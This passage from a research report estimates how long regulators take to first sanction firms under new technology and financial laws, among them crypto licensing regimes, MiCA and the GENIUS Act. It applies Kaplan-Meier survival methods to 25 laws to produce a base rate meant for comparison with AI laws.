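The CFPB's advantage was probably its access to banks. It traced the case to one of its own examinations. Bank examiners can inspect a bank's records routinely, without waiting for a complaint, and a bank that will need regulators' approval for its next merger has a good reason to settle. Examiners also resolve many problems in private, so the bureau may have made a bank change something before its first public action.

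The penalty was well below 1% of Capital One's turnover, but the order still counts as meaningful because it barred the bank from marketing the extras until the bureau accepted a compliance plan.

### Refusals in New York and the UK

New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervised banks and insurers, began an inquiry into virtual currencies in 2013. It published two drafts before it finished the rule in June 2015, according to Davis Polk's *New York's Final "BitLicense" Rule*. Those two years are part of the pacing problem, not the enforcement lag. Existing firms then had 45 days to apply for the new licence, or BitLicense. The department had received 25 applications by 22 September, when it granted the first licence, to the payments company Circle, according to Orrick's *NYDFS Approves Virtual Currency Firm's Application* (2015).

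A firm that applied on time could keep serving New Yorkers until the department decided on its application. The department took more than three and a half years to decide on Bittrex, a Seattle exchange. In April 2019 it refused the application, partly because some customers had opened accounts under names such as Donald Duck, and told Bittrex to stop doing business in the state. The department had apparently turned down lesser-known applicants earlier, so the first binding act came no more than 46 months after the rule.

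The first fine seems to have come in August 2022, when Robinhood's crypto business agreed to pay $30 million over weak anti-money-laundering and cybersecurity controls. The lag was 85 months, even though the regulator was experienced and the rule had almost no grace period. The fine was well above the minimum size for a meaningful sanction.

The UK brought crypto firms under its money laundering regulations in December 2019. From 10 January 2020, new firms had to register with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) before trading. Existing firms had another year, which is why Capital Law's *First conviction secured by FCA for operating illegal crypto ATM network* dates the duty to January 2021. The FCA could not process the applications in time, so it gave waiting firms temporary registration, which it later extended. By January 2023 it had registered 41 firms out of about 300 applicants,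 and most of the others had withdrawn.

One applicant the FCA refused was GidiPlus, which ran crypto cash machines. The FCA's *Olumide Osunkoya sentenced to 4 years for illegally operating crypto ATM network* dates the refusal to December 2021, while Lewis Silkin's *Individual pleads guilty to running illegal crypto ATMs* (2024) gives November. The FCA had found the company's customer checks inadequate and concluded that its director, Olumide Osunkoya, had misled three banks about the nature of the business. The FCA may have refused other firms earlier, so the delay before its first binding act was at most 24 months.

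Osunkoya kept the machines running anyway, at first through the company and later on his own. They handled £2.6 million between 29 December 2021 and 8 September 2023, according to the FCA, and he typically charged a markup of 30% to 60%. In September 2024 the FCA charged him in its first criminal prosecution for unregistered crypto business. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in February 2025. Only part of the sentence was for trading without registration, which carries a maximum of two years. He had also used false identity documents and possessed criminal property.

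The sentence came 62 months after the UK adopted the rules and about 38 months after the refusal. A refusal works quickly when the firm obeys it. If the firm ignores it, the regulator must find and prove the breach, as under any other law, and in this case it had to prove it to the criminal standard.

Osunkoya's sentence is hard to call meaningful, since his business was small and had already stopped. By the end of 2025, the FCA was not known to have penalized a large exchange under the registration rules. In July 2024 it fined a British payments company owned by Coinbase, one of the largest American exchanges, £3.5 million, but under older rules on electronic money.

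### Japan after the Coincheck theft

Japan's parliament passed its law on crypto exchanges in May 2016, after the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox collapsed. From April 2017, exchanges had to register with the Financial Services Agency, which already regulated banks and securities firms. Exchanges already operating could continue while the agency reviewed their applications.

Coincheck was still waiting when thieves took 58 billion yen of its customers' cryptocurrency on 26 January 2018. The agency issued a business improvement order three days later (The Japan Times, 2018). The order was binding and appears to have been the first sanction on an exchange under the new law. It came 20 months after the law was enacted and 10 months after it took effect.

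The agency then looked at Coincheck's competitors. On 8 March it punished seven exchanges and suspended two of them (Uranaka and Wilson, 2018, *Japan's FSA issues punishments to cryptocurrency exchanges*). FSHO, one of the two, had to close for a month. The agency ordered Coincheck to overhaul its management, protect its customers, guard against money laundering and report its progress by 22 March. This second order to Coincheck came 21 months after enactment and counts as the first meaningful sanction.

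Japan's first refusal came only in June 2018, when the agency rejected FSHO's application. Japan had already imposed a sanction by then, whereas in the UK, and probably in New York, a refusal came first.

The theft explains most of the speed, but the licensing law also helped. Its transitional rule let the Financial Services Agency give orders to exchanges it had not yet approved, and Coincheck had good reason to cooperate because it still wanted to register. It registered in January 2019 under a new owner. But the same rule had let Coincheck hold billions of yen for customers before the agency had approved its security. Registration did not guarantee sound risk management either. GMO Coin, one of the seven exchanges punished in March, was already registered, and the agency's inspectors found that it had not properly managed the risks in its computer systems.

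### The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation

The EU enacted its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) on 31 May 2023. Its rules for issuers of stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a steady value) applied from 30 June 2024. Most of its other rules, including those on licensing exchanges, applied from 30 December 2024. Both dates appear in *Article 149 Entry into force and application*, published by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

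Exchanges and other service providers already trading lawfully could continue until 1 July 2026 or until a regulator decided on their application, whichever came first. Member states could shorten or abolish this period. ESMA's *List of grandfathering periods decided by Member States* (2024) shows 18 months for Bulgaria and Estonia, 12 for Germany, Ireland and Greece, and six for the Netherlands. Some countries later changed the periods they had announced. Lakeman, Arizón and Pizeta (2025), in *MiCA Cliff Edge Risk in Spain Mitigated as ESMA Updates List*, report that Spain lengthened its period late in 2025, following adjustments in other countries.

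ESMA recorded no MiCA sanctions for 2024, according to GRC Report's *ESMA's Sanctions Snapshot Shows Stable Enforcement but Rising Fines Across Europe*. The earliest one found is from Italy, where the markets regulator Consob ordered an operator called Dobibo on 12 February 2025 to stop offering crypto services to Italians without a licence. Consob's *Resolution no. 23422* (2025) relies on a power to order an immediate stop, without warning, whenever it has reason to assume someone is trading without authorization. Consob acted against a second operator, Fameexn, on the same day and described the two orders as its first use of MiCA.

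Consob's order against Dobibo came 20 months after the law's enactment and only six weeks after its application date. The order is a sanction but not a meaningful one, because Dobibo's owners had registered its websites anonymously and could presumably open another site under a new name.

Germany had a more serious case against Ethena, the issuer of USDe, a token designed to track the dollar, with about 5.4 billion in circulation. Ethena began issuing in Germany two days before the stablecoin rules applied and sought a licence one day before the deadline for using the transitional exemption. The financial regulator, BaFin, found serious problems while reviewing the application. On 21 March 2025, it froze the token's reserves and barred new business (BaFin, *Ethena GmbH*, 2025).

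Ethena did not fully comply, and BaFin imposed a coercive fine of €600,000 on 4 April. The company had withdrawn its application the day before, which ended the exemption that had allowed it to trade. On 14 April, 22 months after enactment, BaFin therefore ordered it to wind up the business.

That order is the best candidate for MiCA's first meaningful sanction because it closed a business of exactly the kind that the stablecoin rules cover. However, Ethena filed an objection, so the order was enforceable but not yet final, although the company agreed that June to a plan for redeeming its tokens. Most of the tokens also came from outside Germany, and a sister company in the British Virgin Islands continued to issue them.

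The lag is much longer if only final, published fines count. On 14 August 2026 Austria's Financial Market Authority (FMA) announced a €70,000 fine on Bitpanda, a large exchange based in Vienna. The company had filed a required disclosure document late and advertised before publishing it. Its advertising also lacked a compulsory warning, a phone number and an email address, according to the FMA. The FMA described the fine as its first published final penalty under MiCA, though Chmiel (2026), in *First Published MiCA Case Sees Bitpanda Fined EUR 70,000 in Austria*, cautions that it may not be the first in the EU. The fine came 38 months after enactment, almost twice the lag to the Italian order.

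Fines under earlier laws can cause the opposite mistake. After MiCA began to apply, the Dutch central bank (DNB) could still fine a crypto company for operating without the registration that Dutch law had required since May 2020. DNB's *Fine for crypto service provider for offering crypto services in the Netherlands* describes one such penalty, which is not evidence of how quickly MiCA was enforced.

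The end of MiCA's transition period probably affected more firms than any of these decisions did. Turner (2026), in *Europe's Crypto Reset Is Underway as Venga Joins the First Wave*, counts 244 authorized providers on 1 July 2026, compared with about 3,000 firms registered under the old national systems. This drop somewhat overstates the effect, because registration had been cheap in some countries and a firm could register in several. By late July the number of authorized firms had risen to about 300, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The post-MiCAR era* (2026).

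Binance, one of the largest exchanges, was among those without a licence. Its application in Greece failed a week before the deadline, as Howcroft, O'Donnell and Canepa reported in *Binance vows to stay in Europe despite licence setback*. Officials worried about its past money-laundering penalties and complex structure. Binance said it would look for another route to a licence, but Turner describes it as winding down its EU services as the deadline arrived. MiCA thus put Binance's European business at risk 37 months after enactment, without a fine.

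### How the deadline for safer payments slipped

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted on 25 November 2015, shows how a deadline can move after enactment. One of its main duties, strong customer authentication, requires banks and other payment firms to check a payer's identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a code sent to a phone.

The directive set this duty to begin 18 months after detailed technical standards entered into force, so any delay in writing the standards also delayed the duty. The European Banking Authority (EBA) sent its draft standards to the Commission in February 2017. The Commission made changes and published the final version in March 2018, which set the application date at 14 September 2019, 46 months after enactment.

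Three months before that date, the EBA accepted that much of the market for online card payments would not be ready. A check at an online checkout works only if the bank, the card network, the payment processor and the shop have all updated their systems. The directive placed the duty on payment firms, and regulators could not order shops to update faster. Banks that applied the rule strictly in September would have had to decline many genuine purchases. The EBA let national regulators give firms more time and later set the extension to end on 31 December 2020. Some countries, including Germany and France, phased in the checks over the following months.

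The FCA postponed UK enforcement for online shopping three times, first to March 2021, then to September 2021 because of the pandemic, and finally to 14 March 2022. The duty should have applied 46 months after the directive's enactment, but full enforcement could take 76 months.

The regulators extended the deadline only by promising not to punish firms that were preparing to comply, so the legislation still gave it as September 2019. It's unclear when a regulator first penalized a firm for breaking this duty, so the case is evidence that deadlines can slip, but it can't be used to measure the delay before first enforcement.

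Regulators still make such promises. In June 2025 the EBA advised national authorities to give some crypto firms time to obtain the payment licence they needed in addition to their MiCA licence. That period ended in March 2026, as the Dutch markets regulator AFM told firms.

### The GENIUS Act

The US GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, requires issuers of payment stablecoins to obtain approval. It takes effect 18 months after enactment or 120 days after the federal regulators issue their final rules, whichever comes first. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which will supervise many of the issuers, announced its rule on 21 October 2026, three months after the Act's deadline. Because 120 days from then falls in February, the 18-month limit applies and the Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, the date given in EconoTimes' *GENIUS Act Sets Jan. 18, 2027, Start for Payment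 Stablecoin Issuer Regime* (2026).

The October rule covers reserves, redemption and supervision. It leaves out money laundering and sanctions, which the office will address in a separate rule with the Treasury, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

In early December 2026, 16 months after the Act became law, its licensing duty had not begun, so the absence of sanctions is not evidence that the regulator was slow. The Act also has an unusual safeguard for applicants, which treats a complete application as approved if the regulator does not decide on it within 120 days.

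### Dates and lags

The table gives months from enactment, with months from the application date in brackets. For MiCA, that is the date the relevant part of the regulation began to apply. The CFPB's regime is the only one in the table that doesn't depend on licensing.

| Regime | Enacted | Duties applied | First binding act | First sanction | First meaningful sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
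| US: CFPB | Jul 2010 | Jul 2011 | Jul 2012: 24 (12) | Same decision | Same decision |
| New York: BitLicense | Jun 2015 | Jun 2015 | Apr 2019 at the latest: 46 (46) | Aug 2022: 85 (85) | Same decision |
| Japan: crypto exchanges | May 2016 | Apr 2017 | Jan 2018: 20 (10) | Same decision | Mar 2018: 21 (11) |
| UK: crypto registration | Dec 2019 | Jan 2020; existing firms Jan 2021 | Dec 2021 at the latest: 24 (23) | Feb 2025: 62 (62) | None known by end of 2025: over 72 (over 71) |
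| EU: MiCA | May 2023 | Jun and Dec 2024 | Feb 2025: 20 (1) | Same decision | Apr 2025: 22 (9) |
| US: GENIUS Act | Jul 2025 | Due Jan 2027 | None: over 16 | None: over 16 | None: over 16 |

Licensing did not reliably shorten the wait for a first sanction. The 20-month lags in Japan and the EU are the shortest for any law so far, but Japan's first sanction followed a record theft, and the EU's was an order against anonymous websites. New York and the UK took longer than the CFPB, which did not license firms and had to start as a new agency.

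In two of the four regimes, the wait for a binding decision was clearly shorter than the wait for a sanction. Refusals came at least 38 months before the first sanction in the UK and at least 39 months before it in New York. How long existing firms could operate without a licence depended largely on whether their temporary permission had a fixed end date. Bittrex could trade in New York until the department refused it a licence, whereas under MiCA an exchange without a licence lost its permission on 1 July 2026 even if no regulator had made a decision about it.

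## Estimating the typical delay

About half of technology laws lead to a first sanction within 52 months of enactment, and about half lead to a meaningful one within 63. These medians come from pooling the 25 laws in the last three sections. They are rough because the sample is small and not random.

### The pooled dataset

The set contains nine data protection regimes, ten competition and platform regimes (including South Korea's in-app payment law) and six financial ones. It excludes New York City's hiring law because that is an AI law, and the estimate is meant as a comparison for AI laws. It also excludes the EU's rule on payment checks because the date of the first penalty is unclear.

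California appears twice, once for each of its regulators. Under the general competition laws of India, China and Hong Kong, only a sanction on a large technology company counts as meaningful here. Singapore's first meaningful sanction may have come earlier than the date used. The enforcement-power date is the same as the application date except in California and Brazil, where penalties started later than the duties.

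The table gives lags in months from enactment and from the date enforcement powers took effect. A plus sign means the law had not reached that stage at the age shown, and a dash means the law's main duties had not begun.

| Law | First sanction, from enactment | From power date | First meaningful sanction, from enactment | From power date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: crypto exchanges | 20 | 10 | 21 | 11 |
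| EU: MiCA | 20 | 1 | 22 | 9 |
| US: CFPB | 24 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| UK: Online Safety Act | 24 | 7 | 26+ | 9+ |
| EU: GDPR | 26 | 1 | 33 | 8 |
| EU: Digital Markets Act | 31 | 14 | 31 | 14 |
| China: Anti-Monopoly Law | 36 | 25 | 89 | 78 |
| EU: Digital Services Act | 38 | 27 | 38 | 27 |
| Singapore: data protection | 41 | 22 | 94 | 74 |
| California: CCPA | 50 | 26 | 50 | 26 |
| California: Proposition 24 | 52 | 20 | 52 | 20 |
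| Brazil: LGPD | 59 | 23 | 88+ | 52+ |
| Germany: section 19a | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| South Korea: in-app payments | 62 | 55 | 62 | 55 |
| UK: crypto registration | 62 | 62 | 72+ | 71+ |
| Thailand: data protection | 63 | 27 | 63 | 27 |
| New York: BitLicense | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Hong Kong: Competition Ordinance | 94 | 52 | 162+ | 120+ |
| Illinois: biometric privacy | 98 | 98 | 149 | 149 |
| India: Competition Act | 100 | 24 | 181 | 105 |
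| South Africa: POPIA | 114 | 22 | 118 | 26 |
| India: data protection | 39+ | – | 39+ | – |
| UK: digital markets regime | 19+ | – | 19+ | – |
| Japan: smartphone software | 18+ | 0+ | 18+ | 0+ |
| US: GENIUS Act | 16+ | – | 16+ | – |

### Why averaging the enforced laws gives too short a lag

The 21 laws that have led to a sanction took an average of 55 months to reach the first one. This average probably understates the typical delay because it excludes the four laws that have not yet led to a sanction, and slow laws are more likely to be in that group.

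Epidemiologists call this problem right truncation, and *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* illustrates it with COVID-19. Suppose a researcher lists everyone who had died of the disease by 5 April 2020. Anyone on the list whose symptoms began on 31 March must have died within five days. People who fell ill that day but died later are not on the list yet, so the typical time from first symptoms to death looks shorter than it is.

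The bias grows when many of the cases are recent, as *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* points out about the early stages of an outbreak. Many of the technology laws are recent too, with eight of the 25 dating from September 2022 or later. Four of those eight have led to a sanction, after an average of 28 months, while the 17 older laws took an average of 62 months. The recent average would be lower even if regulators had not become faster, because by December 2026 a law from September 2022 could have shown a delay of at most about 51 months.

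An unenforced law's lag must be longer than its current age, so using that age as the lag also makes the estimate too low. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) used 1,000 simulated patients to test the effect of dropping censored cases, those in which the event has not yet been observed. The true median time to the event was 25, and about 31% of the cases were censored. Dropping those cases gave a median of 22.1, while the Kaplan-Meier method, which keeps them, gave 25.1.

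### The Kaplan-Meier estimate by hand

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates S(t), the probability that a law still has no sanction t months after enactment:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every month up to t in which a first sanction occurred

Here d is the number of laws that led to their first sanction in that month, and n is the number still under observation just before it that had not yet led to one. *Survival Analysis Part I* explains that each case counts for as long as the event is known not to have happened. An unenforced law therefore counts in n up to its present age, but not in d.

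Among five example laws, the delay between passage and first enforcement was 20 months for MiCA, 26 for the GDPR, 50 for California's CCPA and 62 for South Korea's payment law. The fifth, India's data protection act, had gone 39 months without a sanction.

| Month | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 26 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 39 | India's act drops out | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
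| 50 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| 62 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The median is the first month in which S(t) is one half or less, which is month 50. Without India's act, the median of the other four would be 38 months, halfway between the GDPR and the CCPA. India's act has no known lag yet, but it has gone past month 39 without a sanction, so including it raises the estimate by a year.

The method assumes that an unenforced law has the same prospects as any other law that had reached the same age without a sanction. That could be wrong for India, where the main duties don't start until month 45.

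### Medians and quartiles for the whole set

The quartiles in the next table are Kaplan-Meier estimates of how many months it took for a quarter and three quarters of laws to reach each stage. The last column gives a 95% range for the median. Two common formulas for that range disagree, so the column gives the smallest range that covers both. For first sanctions, measured from enactment, one formula gives 31 to 62 months and the other 38 to 85, so the table shows 31 to 85.

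| Measure | Laws (unenforced) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Range for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sanction, from enactment | 25 (4) | 31 | 52 | 63 | 31–85 |
| First sanction, from power date | 22 (1) | 14 | 24 | 52 | 14–55 |
| First meaningful sanction, from enactment | 25 (8) | 38 | 63 | 118 | 38–149 |
| First meaningful sanction, from power date | 22 (5) | 20 | 55 | 85 | 20–105 |

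Even these ranges are probably too narrow. Both formulas use Greenwood's variance estimate, which is too low in small samples, according to *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function*. The ranges are also more likely to miss the true value somewhere along the curve than at any one point. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* describes a simulation with 200 cases per sample, eight times as many as here, in which the usual 95% limits missed some part of the true curve in 61% of runs.

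For first sanctions, correcting for unenforced laws gives the same median and quartiles as using the 21 enforced laws alone. Three of the four unenforced laws were less than 20 months old when last observed, and no law in the set had a sanction by that age, so these three add almost no information yet.

The correction matters more for meaningful sanctions, because several of the laws without one are old. Hong Kong's law had gone 162 months without a penalty on a large technology company. Leaving out the eight unenforced laws would lower the upper quartile from 118 months to 89.

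Roughly half of the wait for a first sanction seems to pass before anyone has the power to impose one. The median delay is 52 months from a law's passage, but 24 months from the date enforcement powers begin. Measuring from the later date makes slow governments look faster, however. It cuts South Africa's delay from 114 months to 22, and it excludes three laws because their main duties have not begun.

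The median delay from the power date to a meaningful sanction is 55 months, but one more early case would have lowered it to 27. An estimated 50.3% of laws still have no meaningful sanction at 27 months, and the next sanction in the set comes at month 55.

### Laws that end before anyone enforces them

*Decisions at the end of the world* (2026) used the Kaplan-Meier method to study the time from the adoption of a rule for protecting Antarctica to the first later measure that revised, replaced or revoked it. Revocation was one of the events of interest in that study, but in a study of enforcement it prevents the event of interest, and the ordinary Kaplan-Meier method cannot deal with that.

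When a law is censored, its first sanction may still come after observation stops. If a legislature repeals a law, or a national law pre-empts (overrides) a state one, no sanction can follow unless the regulator can still pursue old breaches. Statisticians call such a repeal or pre-emption a competing event. Treating it as censoring assumes that the law could still be enforced, which makes enforcement look more likely than it is. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that researchers have interpreted the resulting figure as the probability in an ideal world without competing events.

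Treating competing events as censoring can cause a large error. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of stem cell transplant patients, some of whom died without relapsing. The estimated five-year probability of relapse was 0.515 when those deaths were treated as censoring and 0.316 when they were treated as competing events.

The cumulative incidence estimate avoids the error by adding up the probability of a first sanction month by month:

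C(t) = sum of E × d/n over every month up to t in which a first sanction occurred

E is the probability that a law had been neither enforced nor repealed just before that month. The quantities d and n are defined as before, except that a repealed law permanently leaves n and lowers E.

Suppose India's parliament had repealed its data protection act in month 39 of the five-law example. The first two sanctions contribute 0.2 each, as before. The repeal then lowers E from 0.6 to 0.4, because one of the three remaining laws is gone. The CCPA's sanction in month 50 adds 0.4 × 1/2, or 0.2, and South Korea's in month 62 adds another 0.2. The total is 0.8, the correct share of the five laws that led to a sanction, whereas treating the repeal as censoring would have given 1.

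None of the 25 laws in the pooled set ended before its first sanction, so the two methods give the same estimate. The CCPA was amended before its first penalty, but its duties survived, so the amendment doesn't count as the law's end. The set may lack laws that ended early only because few people still write about them. Adding four laws repealed in month 30 would move the month by which half of all laws had a first sanction from 52 to 61, and about 15% of laws would never have one.

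### How much the choices matter

The next table repeats the estimate from enactment with one choice changed at a time.

| Change | Median, first sanction | Median, first meaningful sanction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 63 |
| Data protection laws removed | 38 | 62 |
| Competition and platform laws removed | 52 | 63 |
| Financial laws removed | 59 | 63 |
| GDPR split into 31 national regimes | 39 | Not estimated |
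| New York City's hiring law added | 59 | 63 |
| Looser test of a meaningful sanction | 52 | 62 |
| Stricter test of a meaningful sanction | 52 | 85 |

The GDPR can count as one law or as many national regimes. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* lists the first national actions in 22 countries, and this report uses those dates when it counts each country separately. The dates are approximate, and some of the actions are not sanctions. The British entry, for example, is a notice that the regulator intended to fine British Airways, so this report uses the British order of July 2018 instead. It counts the nine European countries missing from the list as not yet having enforced the law at the end of 2019.

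Counting the 31 regimes separately lowers the median to 39 months, but it is better to count them as one law. They all had the same enactment date and the same 25-month grace period, so counting them separately gives a single decision by EU legislators more weight than the other 24 laws combined.

The median lag for meaningful sanctions changes little when a field is removed, but this is partly luck. Germany, South Korea and Thailand happen to have lags of 61, 62 and 63 months, and the median stays within that range.

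The estimate changes much more when the test for what counts as enforcement changes. The looser test counts India's fine on its stock exchange and the first cartel penalties in China and Hong Kong. This hardly affects the median, but it lowers the upper quartile from 118 months to 94. For the GDPR and the two Californian regimes, the stricter test counts only action against the largest platforms, and it requires a GDPR fine of about 1% of worldwide revenue. The GDPR's lag then rises from 33 months to 85, both Californian regimes count as unenforced, and the median rises to 85 months. If only action against the biggest companies matters, the estimate of the typical delay is therefore about seven years instead of five.

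Because the set is small, one case can change the estimates substantially. Adding New York City's hiring law, counted as unenforced after 59 months, raises the median time to first sanction from 52 to 59 months and the upper quartile from 63 to 85.

Enforcement may also have become faster. With the unenforced laws included, the median delay is 31 months for laws enacted since September 2022 and 61 months for older ones. But only five of the recent laws are old enough to be informative, and the four that regulators have enforced are all European, so the difference could be due as much to where the laws were passed as to when.

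### Two older records of enforcement

The best published comparison comes from stock markets. *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) lists the year each of 53 countries banned insider trading and the year of its first prosecution, if there had been one by the end of 1998. The paper uses these dates to study the cost of raising capital and does not estimate a typical delay, but the dates are enough to estimate one.

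Thirty-five of the countries had prosecuted someone for insider trading, a median of five years after passing their law. Including the 18 that had not yet done so, using the Kaplan-Meier method, raises the median to eight years, with quartiles of four and 15. The United States, which passed the first such law in 1934, took 27 years. Levine, Lin and Wei (2017) explain in *Insider Trading and Innovation* that the dates come from asking stock exchanges and that unsuccessful prosecutions counted, so the wait for a penalty must have been at least as long.

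The 53 countries are ones whose stock markets were important enough for index companies to track, and two thirds of them had enforced their insider trading laws. *The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) surveyed every country with a stock market and found that 87 had such a law and 38 had prosecuted someone under it. This implies that only about three of the other 34 countries with a law had enforced it. A study limited to well-known markets would therefore have badly overestimated how often countries enforce these laws.

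Foreign bribery laws have been slower still. A treaty in force since 1999 commits its members to punish companies and people who bribe officials abroad. Compliance Week reported that 14 of 38 members had imposed a criminal sanction by December 2011. OECD's *2017 Enforcement of the Anti-Bribery Convention* (2018) counted 23 that had sanctioned someone by the end of 2017 and 21 that never had. By the end of 2024, 16 of 46 had not reported a sanction, according to OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). It thus took about 18 years for half of the members to sanction anyone, although some joined late and had less time.

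These laws differ from technology laws because a government that enforces them punishes its own exporters. American officials held back on enforcement for this reason, even though their law was older than the treaty. Brewster's *Enforcing the FCPA* describes two decades of weak enforcement, while US companies complained that foreign rivals could still pay bribes.

### A usable base rate

The pooled set is probably biased towards short lags. People hear about a technology law because a regulator has used it or because a large jurisdiction passed it, and large jurisdictions have better-funded regulators. An obscure law that nobody ever enforced was unlikely to be included. Writers also like stories of extreme delay, and the set includes two, from Illinois and India, which biases it somewhat towards long lags. The insider trading figures suggest that the omission of unenforced laws has the larger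 effect.

The 25 laws are also not independent pieces of evidence. The European Commission enforces two of them, California and India each supply two, and the UK supplies three. Enforcement can also spread between countries. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011) found that countries where American prosecutors had intervened in a foreign bribery case were twenty times more likely to enforce their own bribery laws. If something similar happens with technology laws, a change in how willing American or EU authorities are to enforce them could shorten or lengthen many lags at once.

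The estimate is also not a reliable guide to laws that are never enforced. S(t) for first sanctions falls to zero at month 114 only because South Africa, the slowest case in the set, eventually imposed one. Under the bribery treaty, many countries have gone a quarter of a century without imposing a sanction.

If nothing else is known about a new technology law, a reasonable starting estimate is that the first sanction will come 4 to 5 years after enactment. The true median could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 7 years. Individual laws vary more, with the middle 80% of the set ranging from 2 to 8.2 years. For the first meaningful sanction, the starting estimate is a little over 5 years, the true median could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 12 years, and the middle 80% of laws range from 2 to 15.1 years.

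## Why some laws are enforced sooner than others

The middle 80% of laws in the pooled set took between 2 and 8.2 years to reach a first sanction. Several causes could explain that spread, but they tend to occur together, so 25 laws are too few to separate them. For example, countries that create a new agency also tend to allow a long grace period. The table splits the set in three ways and gives median lags in months, using the Kaplan-Meier method as before.

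| Group | Laws (unenforced) | First sanction, from enactment | From power date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period under 12 months | 8 (0) | 61 | 55 |
| Grace period of 12 to 25 months | 8 (1) | 26 | 12 |
| Grace period of 32 months or more | 6 (0) | 63 | 23 |
| Inherited regulator | 15 (3) | 36 | 25 |
| New regulator | 9 (1) | 63 | 22 |
| Aimed at a few large platforms | 6 (2) | 38 | 27 |
| Aimed more widely | 19 (2) | 52 | 23 |

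Grace periods here end when enforcement powers begin. The grace-period rows and the last column leave out three laws whose main duties have not started. The regulator rows leave out the Illinois law, which has no regulator.

### Grace periods and new regulators

In the pooled set, the first sanction came soonest under laws with a grace period of one to two years. It took more than twice as long under laws with less than a year. This is unexpected, because nobody can breach a duty that doesn't yet apply, so each month of grace should add a month to the lag.

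Regulators may use the grace period to write procedures and prepare cases, but the difference more likely comes from the mix of laws in each group. Most laws in the middle group come from the EU, the UK and the US, where regulators tend to have money and experience. The group with short grace periods includes Illinois, where lawyers overlooked the law for years, and South Korea, where the commission was paralysed. A two-year grace period would not have helped in either case. Still, the comparison suggests that shortening a grace period won't reliably bring the first sanction forward.

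New regulators have to hire staff and adopt procedures before they can decide anything, and their median lag is 27 months longer than that of inherited regulators. But the gap disappears when the lag is measured from the date enforcement powers began. Legislatures and governments gave new regulators a median of 36 months before their powers began, compared with 11 for inherited ones, and most of the setting up seems to have happened in that time.

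Differences between countries are the main confounder. Many of the new agencies were in places that had never had such a law, where governments had other reasons to hesitate. California is the best test because both kinds of regulator enforced nearly the same rules there. Their lags differed by only two months.

### Secondary rules

A regulator cannot enforce a duty that depends on secondary rules until those rules are written. In Brazil, the authority published its method for calculating fines 54 months after the law passed and issued its first fine five months later.

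Three laws aimed at the same few companies allow a closer comparison. The EU wrote the companies' duties into the Digital Markets Act itself, and issued the first fines 31 months after the law passed. Germany's competition office has to ban practices one company at a time, and its first ban took 61 months. The UK's authority also has to write requirements for each company, and it had imposed none after 19 months. The difference between Germany and the EU may be smaller than it looks, since Google gave the German office binding commitments after 33 months.

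Researchers have studied this stage most closely in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the steps. An agency drafts a proposed rule and, if the rule is significant, sends it to a White House office for a review of up to 90 days. The agency then publishes the proposal and takes public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days but for as long as 180 if the rule is complex. It must respond to the comments and write a final rule, which goes back to the White House for up to another 90 days. Two full reviews and a 60-day comment period add up to eight months, not counting drafting.

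Independent agencies, such as the securities regulator, used to be exempt from this review. A 2025 executive order extended the review to them at every stage of a rule, according to the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025).

Agencies can shorten the process by skipping the comment period in some cases. These include rules on military or foreign affairs, statements that only interpret existing law, and cases where there is "good cause" because comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, although they accepted it for aviation security rules issued in 2003 in response to the September 2001 attacks. Skipping comments can mean more work later. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2012 that agencies using the exception often asked for comments afterwards and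 then frequently amended or finalized the rule in response.

Congress can also write an exemption from either step into the statute. Mark and Scher recommend exempting AI rules from White House review because they expect new models to appear faster than the office can finish its reviews.

### Whether procedure slows rules down

Legal scholars have long argued that these requirements ossified American rulemaking from the mid-1970s. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined this claim at the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife. They collected all of the about 2,800 rules the department put out for comment between 1950 and 1990, and compared those from before 1976 with later ones.

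The department did become slower. It finalized about 90% of the earlier proposals within a year, but only 65% of the later ones. It still finished 90% of the later group within about two years, and only 17 rules in the whole period took five years or more. The share of proposals that became final rules stayed at 88 to 89%.

The subject matter of the rules also changed, so procedure may not have caused the slowdown. Even after 1975, the Fish and Wildlife Service finalized nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but it finalized fewer than 60% of its Endangered Species Act rules that quickly. Those rules often depend on disputed science. The department also explained its proposals more fully, and the average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206.

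Other studies also suggest that procedural requirements do little to slow rules down. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, though less so as a proposal ages. *Ossification's Demise*, by Johnson, found that rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took little longer under the strictest procedures than under lighter ones.

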